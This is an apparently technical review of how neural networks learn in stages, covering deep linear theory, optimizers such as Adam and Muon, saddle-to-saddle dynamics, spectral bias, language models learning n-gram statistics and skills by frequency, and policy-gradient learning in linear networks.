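Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still take sizable steps. If Adam keeps no memory of past gradients, its step depends only on the sign of each gradient. In a linear network whose matrices are diagonal, each weight belongs to a single mode, so this sign method is identical to spectral descent. In an ordinary network, each weight contributes to many modes, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that the path of the singular values is hard to derive.

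The experiments suggest that Adam weakens the order. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent in two-layer ReLU networks, using clusters of artificial data that call for a curved boundary between two classes. It reports that gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible, and that Adam also generalized better on datasets with misleading correlations. In the bright-pixel experiment, however, Adam could do worse than stochastic gradient descent. Adam and AdamW also failed on the missing step in the number sequences.

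Adam does not seem to equalize learning as fully as Muon. In Vasudeva and colleagues' experiment with colored digits, a sign-based relative of Adam took much longer than Muon to improve on digits in the wrong color. According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that Muon's advantage over Adam in language models is concentrated in the weights that store associations, such as feed-forward layers. Dragutinović and colleagues report that Wang's group also found that Muon outperformed Adam in a test on biographical facts of unequal frequency. If Adam already learned rare and common facts equally fast, Muon would have less room to improve on it.

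### Which regime describes large models?

Standard initialization places a two-matrix linear network between the two regimes. A common method gives each weight a variance of 1 divided by the number of connections entering its unit. If the input and hidden layers are equally wide, each mode then starts with |c|² and |d|² close to 1, so G₀ is about 2. In the table for the four living things, this value of G₀ makes the strongest mode only slightly faster than the weakest. A wider hidden layer makes learning lazier if nothing else changes. For example, if the hidden layer has 10,000 units and the input has 100, |c|² is about 100 and the network is firmly lazy.

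Very wide networks can still learn features if developers suitably adjust the initial weights and learning rates in each layer, according to earlier work reviewed by Dominé and colleagues. Large learning rates can also move a network toward the rich regime. The number of units alone therefore doesn't show which regime a model is in.

Varre and colleagues argue that lazy learning fails to capture how practical networks behave, and Dominé and colleagues report a widespread belief that the rich regime accounts for some of these networks' success. But rich learning does not guarantee the order, because a network trained with Muon can build new features while learning them all at the same speed. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet know how to train large models with stochastic gradient descent, because training becomes unstable. Developers therefore normally train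 large language models with a different optimizer from the one for which theorists derived the order.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large dataset, can change the order because some modes start out strong. Suppose two modes have equal singular values, so both need to reach a strength of 1.5, but one starts at 1 and the other at 0.001. Under the equation for balanced layers, the first covers half its remaining distance in 0.3τ, while the second takes 2.4τ to reach half its target. During fine-tuning, a pattern the model already has can therefore change quickly even if the new data support it no more strongly than a pattern the model lacks.

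The balance between layers also affects fine-tuning in two-layer linear networks. Dominé and colleagues found that it worked better and converged faster when they made the second layer stronger than the first after the initial training. They connect this to low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that developers add to a large model and train instead of its original weights. Each pair is a two-layer linear network, so the result might carry over, but they did not test this on large models.

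## Do nonlinear networks also learn in stages, simple before complex?

Many nonlinear networks also learn in stages when they start from small weights, and each stage usually adds some complexity. Theorists have proved only parts of the linear result for these networks. Most proofs cover either networks with one hidden layer or only the first stage of learning in deeper ones. The proofs also use different measures of complexity, such as the number of hidden units or how rapidly a function varies across inputs. A pattern can be simple by these measures without being broadly shared.

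### What changes when a network is nonlinear

Take a network with one ReLU hidden layer and one output. Let u be the weights into a hidden unit and v the weight from that unit to the output. Gradient descent changes u according to

τ du/dt = v × the average of (y − ŷ)x, counting only examples that activate the unit.

A ReLU unit with input weights u learns only from the examples x that activate it, which are those where u·x is positive. In a linear network, every unit learns from every example, so the same two correlation matrices determine how all the units learn. In a ReLU network, each unit has its own correlations, which change whenever u changes direction enough to alter which examples activate the unit. The data therefore have no fixed set of modes that each follow their own equation, and learning one pattern can affect how the network learns the next.

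Correlation matrices can omit structure that a nonlinear network can learn. In exclusive-or, for example, the input-output correlations are zero, so a linear network trains exactly as if every target were 0, but a ReLU network can learn the task.

For networks with smooth nonlinearities, the linear theory is still a good approximation near the start of training. While the weights are small, the output ŷ is close to zero, so the error y − ŷ is close to y. A smooth nonlinearity is also almost linear for small inputs. For example, tanh(0.1) is about 0.0997. The first weight changes therefore depend mainly on the input-output correlations, provided these are not zero.

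### Adding one unit at a time

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives the most general account of the stages. The account applies to any layer that adds up the contributions of similar units, which can be hidden neurons, attention heads, or the small filters that a convolutional network slides across an image. Zhang and colleagues call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units, which means low rank in a linear network and few kinks in a ReLU network.

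The argument starts with a proof that every wide network contains the resting points of narrower ones, meaning points where the gradient is zero. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained to such a point. If we add a second unit with the same input weights and split the original output weight between the two, for instance 30 percent to one and 70 percent to the other, the network still computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. Under mild conditions this point is a saddle, because the extra unit makes it possible to reduce the error further.

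They also prove that a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. ReLU units with proportional weights also stay proportional. A network whose 100 ReLU units fall into two such groups can compute only what a network with two units can. Both results hold for networks of any depth and for any training data.

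Zhang and colleagues analyzed two kinds of network with one hidden layer to explain why training passes near these saddles. In the first, a unit's output is linear in its input weights, as in a deep linear network. The strongest mode then outgrows the others in all the units at once. If the random starting weights have size ε, the weights along the second mode are only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when those along the strongest mode reach order 1. For the four living things, this is about 0.09 when ε is 0.001, and about 0.008 when ε is one millionth.

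In the second kind, a unit's output is quadratic in its input weights. Simplified "linear" attention is an example, because its key and query weights multiply each other. A unit that starts slightly ahead soon grows much larger than the rest. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.0012 and 0.001, the second has reached only 0.006 when the first reaches 1. The attention heads therefore grow one at a time, and the random starting weights determine which grows first.

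In simulations with three modes, making the singular values equal in a linear network removed every plateau except the first, but in linear attention it only shortened the plateaus. Adding attention heads also shortened them, because the largest starting values were then closer together, whereas adding units to the linear network made little difference. Stages in an attention model are therefore weak evidence that the data contain patterns of different strengths.

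We also can't tell which pattern comes first by counting units. A network that has learned only the contrast between canary and salmon is as simple by this measure as one that has learned only the mode shared by all living things, since each needs one unit. In a linear network, the singular values determine which of the two it learns first.

Zhang and colleagues' account of the dynamics is partly heuristic. It does not cover ReLU units, for which they offer simulations. They conjecture that the same two mechanisms operate in deeper networks, and they don't know whether they have found all the saddles.

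*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves part of the missing case, for a network with one hidden layer and a very slightly smoothed ReLU, trained from small weights to sort examples into two classes. Each direction in the input space is scored by how strongly the output of a unit pointing that way correlates with the class labels. The paper proves that early in training, each unit either turns toward one of the highest-scoring directions or stays much smaller than the units that do.

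The number of these directions depends on the data, not the number of units. For exclusive-or there are four, one pointing at each input, which matches the four pathways that Saxe and colleagues gated by hand. The units align with all the highest-scoring directions in the same phase, so the theorem explains why a wide network starts out simple but not why it would add patterns one by one.

### The first escape in deep networks

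Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long a deep network stays near the saddle at zero. They analyzed networks with one output and a smooth nonlinearity such as tanh, trained on squared error by gradient flow (gradient descent with very small steps). The first r weight matrices start with strength ε and the rest with strength around 1.

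With one output, the input-output correlation matrix is a single row of numbers, and its only singular value is the row's length, Γ. Rawal and DeWeese proved that the escape time grows as ε shrinks.

| Number of small matrices | Escape time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| one | τ/Γ |
| two | (τ/Γ) ln(1/ε) |
| three or more | (τ/Γ) ε^(−(r−2)) |

These are the same laws as for a deep linear network, but with the number of small matrices in place of the total number. Here ε is the strength of each small matrix, not of the whole product as in the earlier formula. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the escape time by 10 with three small matrices and by 100 with four. If only two matrices are small, even in a ten-matrix network, the delay grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

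The proof works because the layers of a smooth nonlinear network stay nearly balanced while their activity is small. Rawal and DeWeese tested the result on handwritten digits and small photographs. They set one constant factor from a single condition on the digits, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times for other targets, other starting sizes and the photographs.

The theorem also shows that a network can learn strong and weak patterns at the same time. Suppose the target is the sum of two tanh curves along perpendicular input directions, one three times as strong as the other, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. During the escape, the network learns the linear parts of both curves together, in a ratio of three to one. A linear network would do the same, because with a single output it has only one mode. A network needs several outputs to learn patterns separately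 at this stage, and Rawal and DeWeese leave that case open.

Patterns can also partly cancel each other. If two equally strong patterns point 150 degrees apart, Γ is about 2.7 times smaller than if they were perpendicular, so the escape takes about 2.7 times as long. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two patterns against each other, the observed delays matched this prediction. Across 18 test conditions, Γ predicted escape times with an average error of 0.8 percent, while adding the patterns' strengths and ignoring their directions gave an error of 49 percent.

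Here the network first learns the linear part of the target, and the theorem does not cover the later stage when the network fits the rest. The theorem also requires Γ > 0, which rules out exclusive-or.

ReLU networks need a different method, because ReLU has a kink at zero and is not approximately linear there. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) uses the way a network's output scales with its weights. In a ReLU network with L weight matrices and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L. When the weights are tiny, their proportions therefore change much faster than their overall size. They first settle into fixed proportions, which Bantzis and colleagues call an escape direction, and then grow until the network leaves the saddle.

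They proved that along the fastest escape direction, later matrices are close to rank one. In matrix number ℓ, the second singular value is smaller than the first by a factor that grows slowly, like the fourth root of ℓ. The full bound also contains a constant c that depends on the data, and it restricts only matrices beyond number 81c², so if c is 1, it doesn't restrict the first 81.

The evidence for networks of ordinary depth is therefore mostly experimental. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and its loss plateaued twice. After the first plateau, each weight matrix had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. A second dominant singular value emerged toward the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network.

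In one case, the first step is not the simplest one. The data were eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with targets that alternated between +1 and −1. In a network with three matrices, the fastest escape direction that uses only rank-one matrices has a speed of 0.414, but one whose first matrix has rank two has a speed of 0.5. Wider networks found this faster, more complex direction more often.

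### What happens after the first saddle

Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that deep ReLU networks pass through saddles of increasing "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of dimensions to which a network could reduce its input partway through and still compute the same function. To prove this, they would have to show that gradient descent finds the fastest escape direction, that most matrices stay close to rank one until the next saddle, and that the process then repeats.

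Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, made some progress on later saddles by studying those at which some hidden neurons have no incoming or outgoing weight. They proved that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, the network stays nearby for a long time while its small weights settle into a direction. In their experiments, the network then left and approached another saddle of the same type, with more neurons active. They describe saddle-to-saddle learning throughout training as an open problem for deeper networks.

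*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) gives a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. It measures how hard a target is to learn by its "leap", which is roughly the largest number of new input variables that the network must pick up at once. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of three because the network gets no signal from any smaller part of it, while the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of one because each term adds only one new variable.

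They conjecture that learning time grows as d² for a leap of one or two and as d³ for a leap of three, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the plain product would take about 100 times as long to learn as the sum, even though the sum contains that product. They prove a version of this for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, under technical assumptions about how training proceeds.

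In the exact linear solution, each mode grows independently of the others, but in a nonlinear network, learning a simple pattern can make a complex one learnable in reasonable time.

### Low frequencies first

Another account of "simple before complex" measures complexity by how fast a function varies across its inputs. Neural networks often fit slow variations before rapid ones. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues named this tendency spectral bias in 2019, and Zhi-Qin John Xu and colleagues called it the frequency principle. Tsoy and Konstantinov cite both groups' work among the experiments showing that networks learn simple patterns first.

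For very wide networks in the lazy regime, spectral bias follows from the tangent kernel K, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. If e(x) is the error on input x, then

τ de(x)/dt = −(average over training inputs x′ of K(x, x′) e(x′)).

Since K hardly changes in the lazy regime, the error separates into the kernel's eigenfunctions. These are patterns of error that training shrinks without changing their shape. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as

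e^(−λt/τ),

so the network removes half of it in 0.69τ/λ. As *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes in its review of this theory, the eigenfunctions of the starting kernel determine which functions such networks favor, and common architectures favor simple ones.

Slow variations usually have larger eigenvalues because a training step changes the outputs for similar inputs in the same direction. The steps on neighboring examples therefore reinforce one another if the error is positive throughout a region, and largely cancel if it alternates between positive and negative.

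The eigenvalues can be calculated exactly when the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the network has one very wide ReLU hidden layer. The eigenfunctions are then waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats around the circle. The values in the table are for a network whose weights start with a variance of 1, whose hidden-layer biases start at zero, and whose output is divided by the square root of the number of hidden units.

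| Frequency | Eigenvalue with biases | Half learned with biases | Half learned without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.351 | 2.0τ | 2.8τ |
| 2 | 0.079 | 8.8τ | 8.8τ |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 62τ | never |
| 4 | 0.0086 | 81τ | 81τ |
| 5 | 0.0041 | 171τ | never |

A ReLU network with biases learns waves on a circle in order of frequency, but a small change in architecture, removing the biases, breaks that order. The network then learns frequency 4 but can never learn frequency 3. Without a bias, each ReLU unit computes half its weighted input plus half the absolute value of that input. The first part is a wave of frequency 1, and the second has the same value at opposite points of the circle. A wave of frequency 3 has opposite signs at those points, so no combination of the units can produce it.

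The input encoding can also reverse this order. The inputs above are cos φ and sin φ, the coordinates of a point at angle φ. If the network instead receives cos 5φ and sin 5φ, a wave that repeats five times in φ repeats only once around the new input circle. That wave is then half learned after 2.0τ instead of 171τ. The network cannot express a wave of frequency 1 in φ at all, because angles 72° apart now give the same input.

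The targets do not affect this order. Suppose the target contains a wave of frequency 5 that is ten times as strong as its wave of frequency 2. The lazy network still takes 8.8τ to learn half of the weaker wave and 171τ to learn half of the stronger one, even though the stronger one accounts for 99 percent of the squared error. By contrast, in a two-matrix linear network that starts from small weights, a mode initially grows ten times as fast if its singular value is ten times as large.

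Spectral bias gives less support than the linear theory to the idea that networks learn widely useful behavior first. A low-frequency pattern is broad in that it gives similar inputs similar outputs, but helping with many outputs doesn't make the network learn it sooner. A behavior useful for many tasks could also be high-frequency if it depends on fine details of the input.

### Different meanings of "simple"

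The accounts agree that training often moves from simple to complex, but not on what a network should learn first.

| Account | What "simple" means | What determines the order | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear theory | few modes | singular values, from inputs and targets | later stages from ordinary random weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | few units | singular values or random starting weights | dynamics of deeper networks |
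| Rawal and DeWeese | the linear part of the target | correlation of inputs with the target | everything after the first escape, and several outputs |
| Bantzis and colleagues | low bottleneck rank | speed of escape | whether training finds the fastest direction, and later saddles |
| *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* | few new inputs at each step | how the target's terms build on one another | the general conjecture |
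| Spectral bias | low frequency | architecture and inputs | the order once the kernel changes |

A function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. On the circle, a single ReLU unit is as simple as possible by unit count, but its output contains waves of frequency 4, 6 and higher. A pure wave of frequency 2 is simple by frequency, but a network needs many ReLU units to approximate it closely.

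The accounts also apply under different conditions. Spectral bias in the form derived here needs a nearly constant kernel, which usually means large starting weights, while the saddle-to-saddle results mostly need small starting weights. If a network learns the smooth parts of a target before the detailed parts, either account could explain it. Changing the strength of one part of the target would help distinguish them, because this changes relative learning times in the linear theory but not in the kernel theory.

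### When complexity does not rise in steps

Large random starting weights usually remove the stages in nonlinear networks too, because they put the network far from any state in which it behaves like a narrower one. But the structure of the starting weights can matter more than their size. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large weights that were close to low rank. The loss fell quickly right away, then went through the usual plateaus and drops. When the starting weights already had about the rank the task required, the loss fell smoothly throughout, but the network still reached the low-rank solution typical of the rich regime.

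Nonlinearity can also prevent learning in stages. A tanh network that starts with small weights behaves almost linearly at first, so its hidden units line up along one direction. But units with proportional weights do not keep them proportional as the weights grow, because doubling a tanh unit's input weights does not double its output. Nothing then keeps the network close to a one-unit solution, and Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks with one hidden layer do not generally learn in stages by moving from saddle to saddle.

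Complexity can even fall late in training. For data with a pattern like exclusive-or, Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the preference for few features grew stronger as the error approached zero. Their proof assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a particular way, an assumption they checked by experiment. They suggested that features from the middle of training might transfer better to new tasks, and that networks trained to a very small error might be harder to fine-tune. Experiments on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph supported this. Such pairs are often used to test whether a network uses only the easier of two cues, an extreme simplicity bias that *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports.

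## Do language models learn common patterns before rare ones?

Language models generally learn common patterns before rare ones. Early in training, their predictions mostly reflect how often each word occurs, and later they depend more on the preceding words. But in ordinary text the simplest patterns are usually also the most frequent, so models could learn them first because they are simple or because they are frequent. This order is also weak evidence for the linear theory, in which the order of learning depends on singular values.

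### Averages before finer statistics

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied networks trained on images. They proposed that a network first uses the averages of its inputs, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later relations among three or more inputs. Researchers call this tendency the distributional simplicity bias.

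To test it, they made three imitations of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The crudest kept only each class's average image and pixel covariances. The other two came from image generators and kept more of the finer structure. They trained copies of the same network on the real photographs and on each imitation, then tested them all on real photographs. The copy trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps. The copies trained on the two better imitations kept up for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

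Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in several other architectures and in a network pretrained on another image dataset, which made its starting weights large and correlated. The linear theory doesn't guarantee the order it predicts from such starting weights.

They worked out the cause in a single unit with one list of weights. While the weights are small, their changes depend on the difference between the class averages, which is an input-output correlation. As the weights grow, their changes also depend on the correlations among the inputs, and later on more complicated statistics. A linear network could complete only the first two stages, because it learns only from those two kinds of correlation.

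The single unit has no depth but still goes through these stages, so the cause differs from the one that orders modes in a deep linear network. The linear theory predicts which patterns within the input-output correlations a network learns first. The distributional bias is the tendency to use these correlations before more complicated statistics. A network could show either tendency without the other.

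*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reversed the test by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. Some images from one class were altered to match the averages and covariances of a second class. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned more than 40 percent of these images to the second class, compared with 10 percent by chance. The networks also classified artificial images that had the averages and covariances of a real class but no finer structure. Their loss on these images fell early in training and later rose. By the end of training, their accuracy on them was often below chance.

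### Single words, pairs and longer phrases

For text, the counterparts of these statistics are n-gram frequencies. A word's unigram frequency is its share of all the words. Its bigram probability is the chance that it follows the word before it, and a 5-gram probability takes the previous four words into account. The same study proved that if each word has its own input unit, the averages, covariances and higher statistics of the input are n-gram frequencies. The distributional bias therefore predicts that a language model will learn unigrams first, then bigrams, then longer phrases. (In practice, models process tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

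The study tested this on Pythia, a public family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many saved checkpoints. It measured each checkpoint's loss on artificial text that reproduced only the unigram or bigram frequencies of the training data. The loss fell to a low point between training steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text than for bigram text, and then rose until about step 1,000.

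The loss then fell again, unlike the loss on images. In the largest model, predictions now improved through each passage, which suggests that the model was inferring the kind of text from the passage itself. In smaller models, the loss rose again late in training.

The unigram stage resembles the early period of training when linear networks give the same answer for every input, because a language model that ignores context does best by predicting each word at its overall frequency.

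Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for the same sequence in 1,418 checkpoints. The checkpoints came from transformers of up to 12 billion parameters and small models of two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences that did not appear in its training data. The correlation between these probabilities and unigram frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with bigrams and then with longer n-grams of up to five words.

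Since common words also tend to appear in common phrases, they used a regression to separate the two influences. It predicted the models' log-probabilities from a word's unigram frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. At first, the weight on unigram frequency rose sharply while the weight on 5-gram probability dipped slightly below zero. Then the unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose. When unigram frequency had the most influence, the three predictors together explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation in log-probabilities.

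The shift was larger in bigger models but never complete. Michaelov and colleagues found that, late in training, models still gave frequent words too much probability relative to their 5-gram probabilities. The order of learning was consistent across three architectures, which suggests that it comes more from the task of predicting text than from any one design, although the Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained only briefly.

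### Relations among many words

An n-gram covers only neighboring words. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) studied relations between words anywhere in a passage. A relation of order three, for example, involves three words jointly and does not reduce to relations between pairs.

They first built simplified transformers in which the number of layers limits how many words a learned relation can involve. With n layers the limit is 2^(n−1) + 1, so two, four and six layers can capture relations of up to 3, 9 and 33 words. They trained these models on short children's stories, then used them to rewrite passages so that only relations up to a chosen order remained. Finally, they trained a standard transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories and tested it on the rewritten texts.

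The model's loss was almost the same on all the texts for about the first 6,000 steps. It changed little after about 10,000 steps on text limited to order three, and it leveled off at about 30,000 steps on text limited to order nine. On text of order 33, it was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps. A small model trained to predict the next word gave similar results. Its loss on low-order text leveled off within 500 steps, while its loss on higher-order text kept falling.

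This model's overall loss fell in a single smooth drop, so a loss curve without visible stages does not rule out learning in order. Rende and colleagues saw clear plateaus only in an experiment on artificial sequences with relations of order four. They caution that the rewriting method may leave unintended correlations in the text, which would blur the differences between orders.

### A small part of the network that predicts from one word

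Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the weights in transformers that produce bigram predictions, which predict the next token from the current one alone. They froze each model and trained a mask that switched off as many weights as possible while the rest still made bigram predictions. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they found a subnetwork with 0.17 percent of the weights, excluding those that encode and decode tokens, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with true bigram predictions.

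Finding these subnetworks doesn't show that training produced them, because the same search also found some in randomly initialized models, though those matched bigrams less well. Removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model gives better evidence. The model could then only repeat a single frequent token, whereas removing a random set of weights of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

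The full billion-parameter model's predictions were closest to bigrams early in training. The subnetwork's predictions were closest to bigrams at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps later. Chang and Bergen conclude that the model kept learning bigrams after its overall behavior had moved away from them. Similarly, an early mode in a linear network can keep growing while later modes change the output. The time when a behavior is most visible therefore does not reliably indicate when the network finishes learning it.

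### Skills in order of frequency

An earlier hypothesis concerns skills and facts instead of word statistics. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why a language model's average loss falls smoothly with size and training even though some abilities appear suddenly. They proposed that models learn many separate skills, called quanta, starting with those that most often help predict text. The average loss would fall smoothly because it combines the effects of thousands of skills, even though each is learned abruptly.

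The hypothesis leads to a power law in three steps. First, rank the skills by frequency and suppose that the skill of rank k helps on a share of the examples

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)),

where α is a positive constant. Next, suppose that every skill reduces the loss equally on the examples that need it. After a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others, which is roughly n^(−α). Finally, suppose that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, as it is for separate tasks in a linear network. The number of skills learned by step S then grows as S^(1/(α+1)), and the avoidable loss shrinks as

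S^(−α/(α+1)).

With α = 0.4, the tenth most common skill is about 25 times rarer than the first. A model trained ten times as long learns about five times as many skills, and its avoidable loss nearly halves. If model size, rather than training time, is the limit and every skill needs the same number of parameters, the avoidable loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −α.

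Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training small ReLU networks on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Each task used a different set of three bits, and some tasks appeared more often than others. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each task dropped suddenly, while the average loss across tasks fell smoothly.

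Every task was equally complicated, so frequency alone can lead networks to learn some tasks before others. Singular values cannot explain this order, because no single bit is correlated with the answer to any task. The networks were trained with Adam, which rescales the updates, but this did not remove the effect of frequency here.

The evidence from language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which the model's gradients were similar, treating each group as a skill. Group size fell as rank to the power −1.24. The hypothesis predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This comparison tests how frequent the skills are, not the order in which the model learned them. Predictions for most tokens also improved at several model sizes, so either each prediction depends on several skills or the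 skills are not discrete.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports part of the hypothesis by deriving a power law of skill frequencies from a model of the data. But it suggests that networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel, as modes are learned in the exact linear solution.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis often predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. For optimizers that rescale updates, the paper proposes instead that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its frequency rank. Models would still learn frequent skills first, but rare skills would lag less. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill would take 10 times as long as the first, rather than the 25 times that the original hypothesis predicts.

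### Three meanings of "common"

A pattern can be called common because it applies to many examples, involves few words, or has a large singular value. These properties often occur together. For instance, overall word frequency is relevant to every prediction, requires no context, and probably corresponds to a large singular value.

Common patterns are sometimes longer than rare ones. In computer code, the rule that a closing bracket must match an opening one applies very often, but the two brackets may be far apart, so short phrases do not capture it. The link between "Hong" and "Kong" involves only two words but applies rarely.

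A more common pattern does not always have a larger singular value. In a linear network that predicts the next word from the current one, the input-output correlation matrix records how often each pair of adjacent words occurs. Suppose "Hong" makes up one word in 1,000, "Kong" always follows it, and "Kong" appears nowhere else. The pair then forms a mode with a singular value of 0.001. Suppose also that ten other words are each as common as "Hong", and that each is followed by one of ten further words, all equally likely and found nowhere else. This second pattern applies ten times as often as the first, but its singular value is also 0.001, because each of the hundred possible pairs occurs only once in 10,000 words. A two-matrix linear network that starts both modes at the same strength would learn them at the same time.

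The language studies above compare frequencies or n-gram lengths, not singular values. A closer parallel to the linear theory comes from OpenFold, a large network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research on how training shapes models, describes OpenFold's early predictions as close to the best possible flattened versions of its final ones, as if the network learned one spatial dimension at a time. An SVD finds the directions in which a shape varies most, and the best flattened version keeps only those. But the paper notes that it is unclear which theory of simplicity bias explains the result, or whether any would have predicted it.

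### Is it frequency or simplicity?

Biderman and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt. Networks may learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are frequent, either in nature or because of how people collect data.

Simpler patterns in text tend to be more frequent, partly because a phrase cannot occur more often than the words and shorter phrases it contains. Longer n-grams are therefore rarer on average. The regression by Michaelov and colleagues separates the influence of single words from that of phrases, but it cannot separate the effect of simplicity from that of frequency, because single words are both simpler and more frequent.

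Frequency alone cannot explain the learning order in every network. The single unit that Refinetti and colleagues analyzed used averages before covariances because its weights started small, although both were properties of the same examples. The lazy networks in the previous section learned slow waves before fast ones, even though all inputs were equally frequent and the fast wave was stronger. But the 500 artificial tasks show that frequency can set the order when complexity is equal. Frequency and complexity can therefore both affect the order in small networks, but their relative importance in language models remains uncertain.

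An experiment could separate them by adding invented words to a model's training text. Suppose the words always come in threes, with two possible words for each position. Under a one-word rule, the second word alone determines the third. Under a two-word rule, the third word depends on the combination of the first two, and neither alone helps predict it. Each rule would have its own set of words, and both sets would appear equally often.

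If the model learned the one-word rule much earlier than the two-word rule, that would be evidence of a bias toward simpler rules. A small lead would not be enough, because the two-word rule has four cases and the one-word rule has two, so each case of the two-word rule appears half as often. Researchers could then make the two-word rule more frequent until the model learned both at the same time. Any increase needed beyond a factor of two would measure the strength of the bias.

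A second test could isolate the effect of the singular value. It would use ten invented words, all equally common, each with its own partner. Half the time a word's own partner would follow it, and half the time one of the ten partners would follow at random. The model could learn both which words are partners and which partner belongs to which word. Both patterns involve pairs of words, and each applies in half the cases, but the group pattern's singular value is twice as large.

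A two-matrix linear network starting from a strength of 0.001 would take nearly twice as long to half-learn the individual partners as to half-learn the group. A one-matrix network would learn both at the same pace. If a language model also learned the group first, neither frequency nor phrase length would explain the order.

The invented words would have to appear at a steady rate throughout training. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models memorize text most readily about 10 to 20 percent of the way through, so a pattern concentrated in that period could be learned more easily for reasons unrelated to its overall frequency.

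## Does the result carry over to learning from reward?

The result fully carries over only at the start of training. When a deep linear network with small weights learns from reward, the strongest mode in a table of rewards grows first, much as in supervised learning. The table then changes, because it depends on how often the network tries each action. If one action gives a moderate reward in many tasks, the network can come to favor it early and may then try the better actions too rarely to learn from them.

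### The policy gradient in a linear network

In reinforcement learning, the network never sees the correct output. It receives a situation x, takes an action a and gets a reward r(x,a). Its policy is the probability it gives to each action in each situation. A two-matrix linear network can represent a policy by computing a score for every action, z = W₂W₁x, and converting the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

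π(a|x) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b).

The average reward in situation x is V(x) = Σ_a π(a|x) r(x,a). Raising the score of action a makes that action more likely and all the others less likely, so V(x) changes at the rate

π(a|x) A(x,a), where A(x,a) = r(x,a) − V(x).

A is the advantage, the amount by which the action pays more than the current average. A policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. By the chain rule, the two matrices then follow

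τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀG and τ dW₂/dt = GW₁ᵀ,

where G is the sum over situations of probability × advantage × input. With one-hot inputs, G is a table with a row for each action and a column for each situation. These are the supervised equations with G in place of the error matrix Σ − W₂W₁C.

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, estimates G by trying actions. After each attempt, it makes the chosen action more likely in proportion to the reward. On average, these updates follow the equations above, whether or not the algorithm first subtracts a baseline, such as V(x), from the reward.

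While the weights are tiny, all the scores are close to zero, so the policy is close to uniform. G is then the table of advantages under a uniform policy, divided by the number of actions. Its SVD gives the modes, and each mode grows at a rate of 2s/τ, where s is its singular value in G. At this stage, the linear result applies with little change.

### What changes as the policy improves

In supervised learning with squared error, each mode has a fixed singular value and a fixed final strength. In reward learning, neither is fixed, because the probabilities and advantages in G depend on the policy. An action with a reward of 0.6 has a positive advantage while the average reward is below 0.6 and a negative one once the average rises above it. Training can therefore strengthen a behavior and later suppress it, even though its reward never changes.

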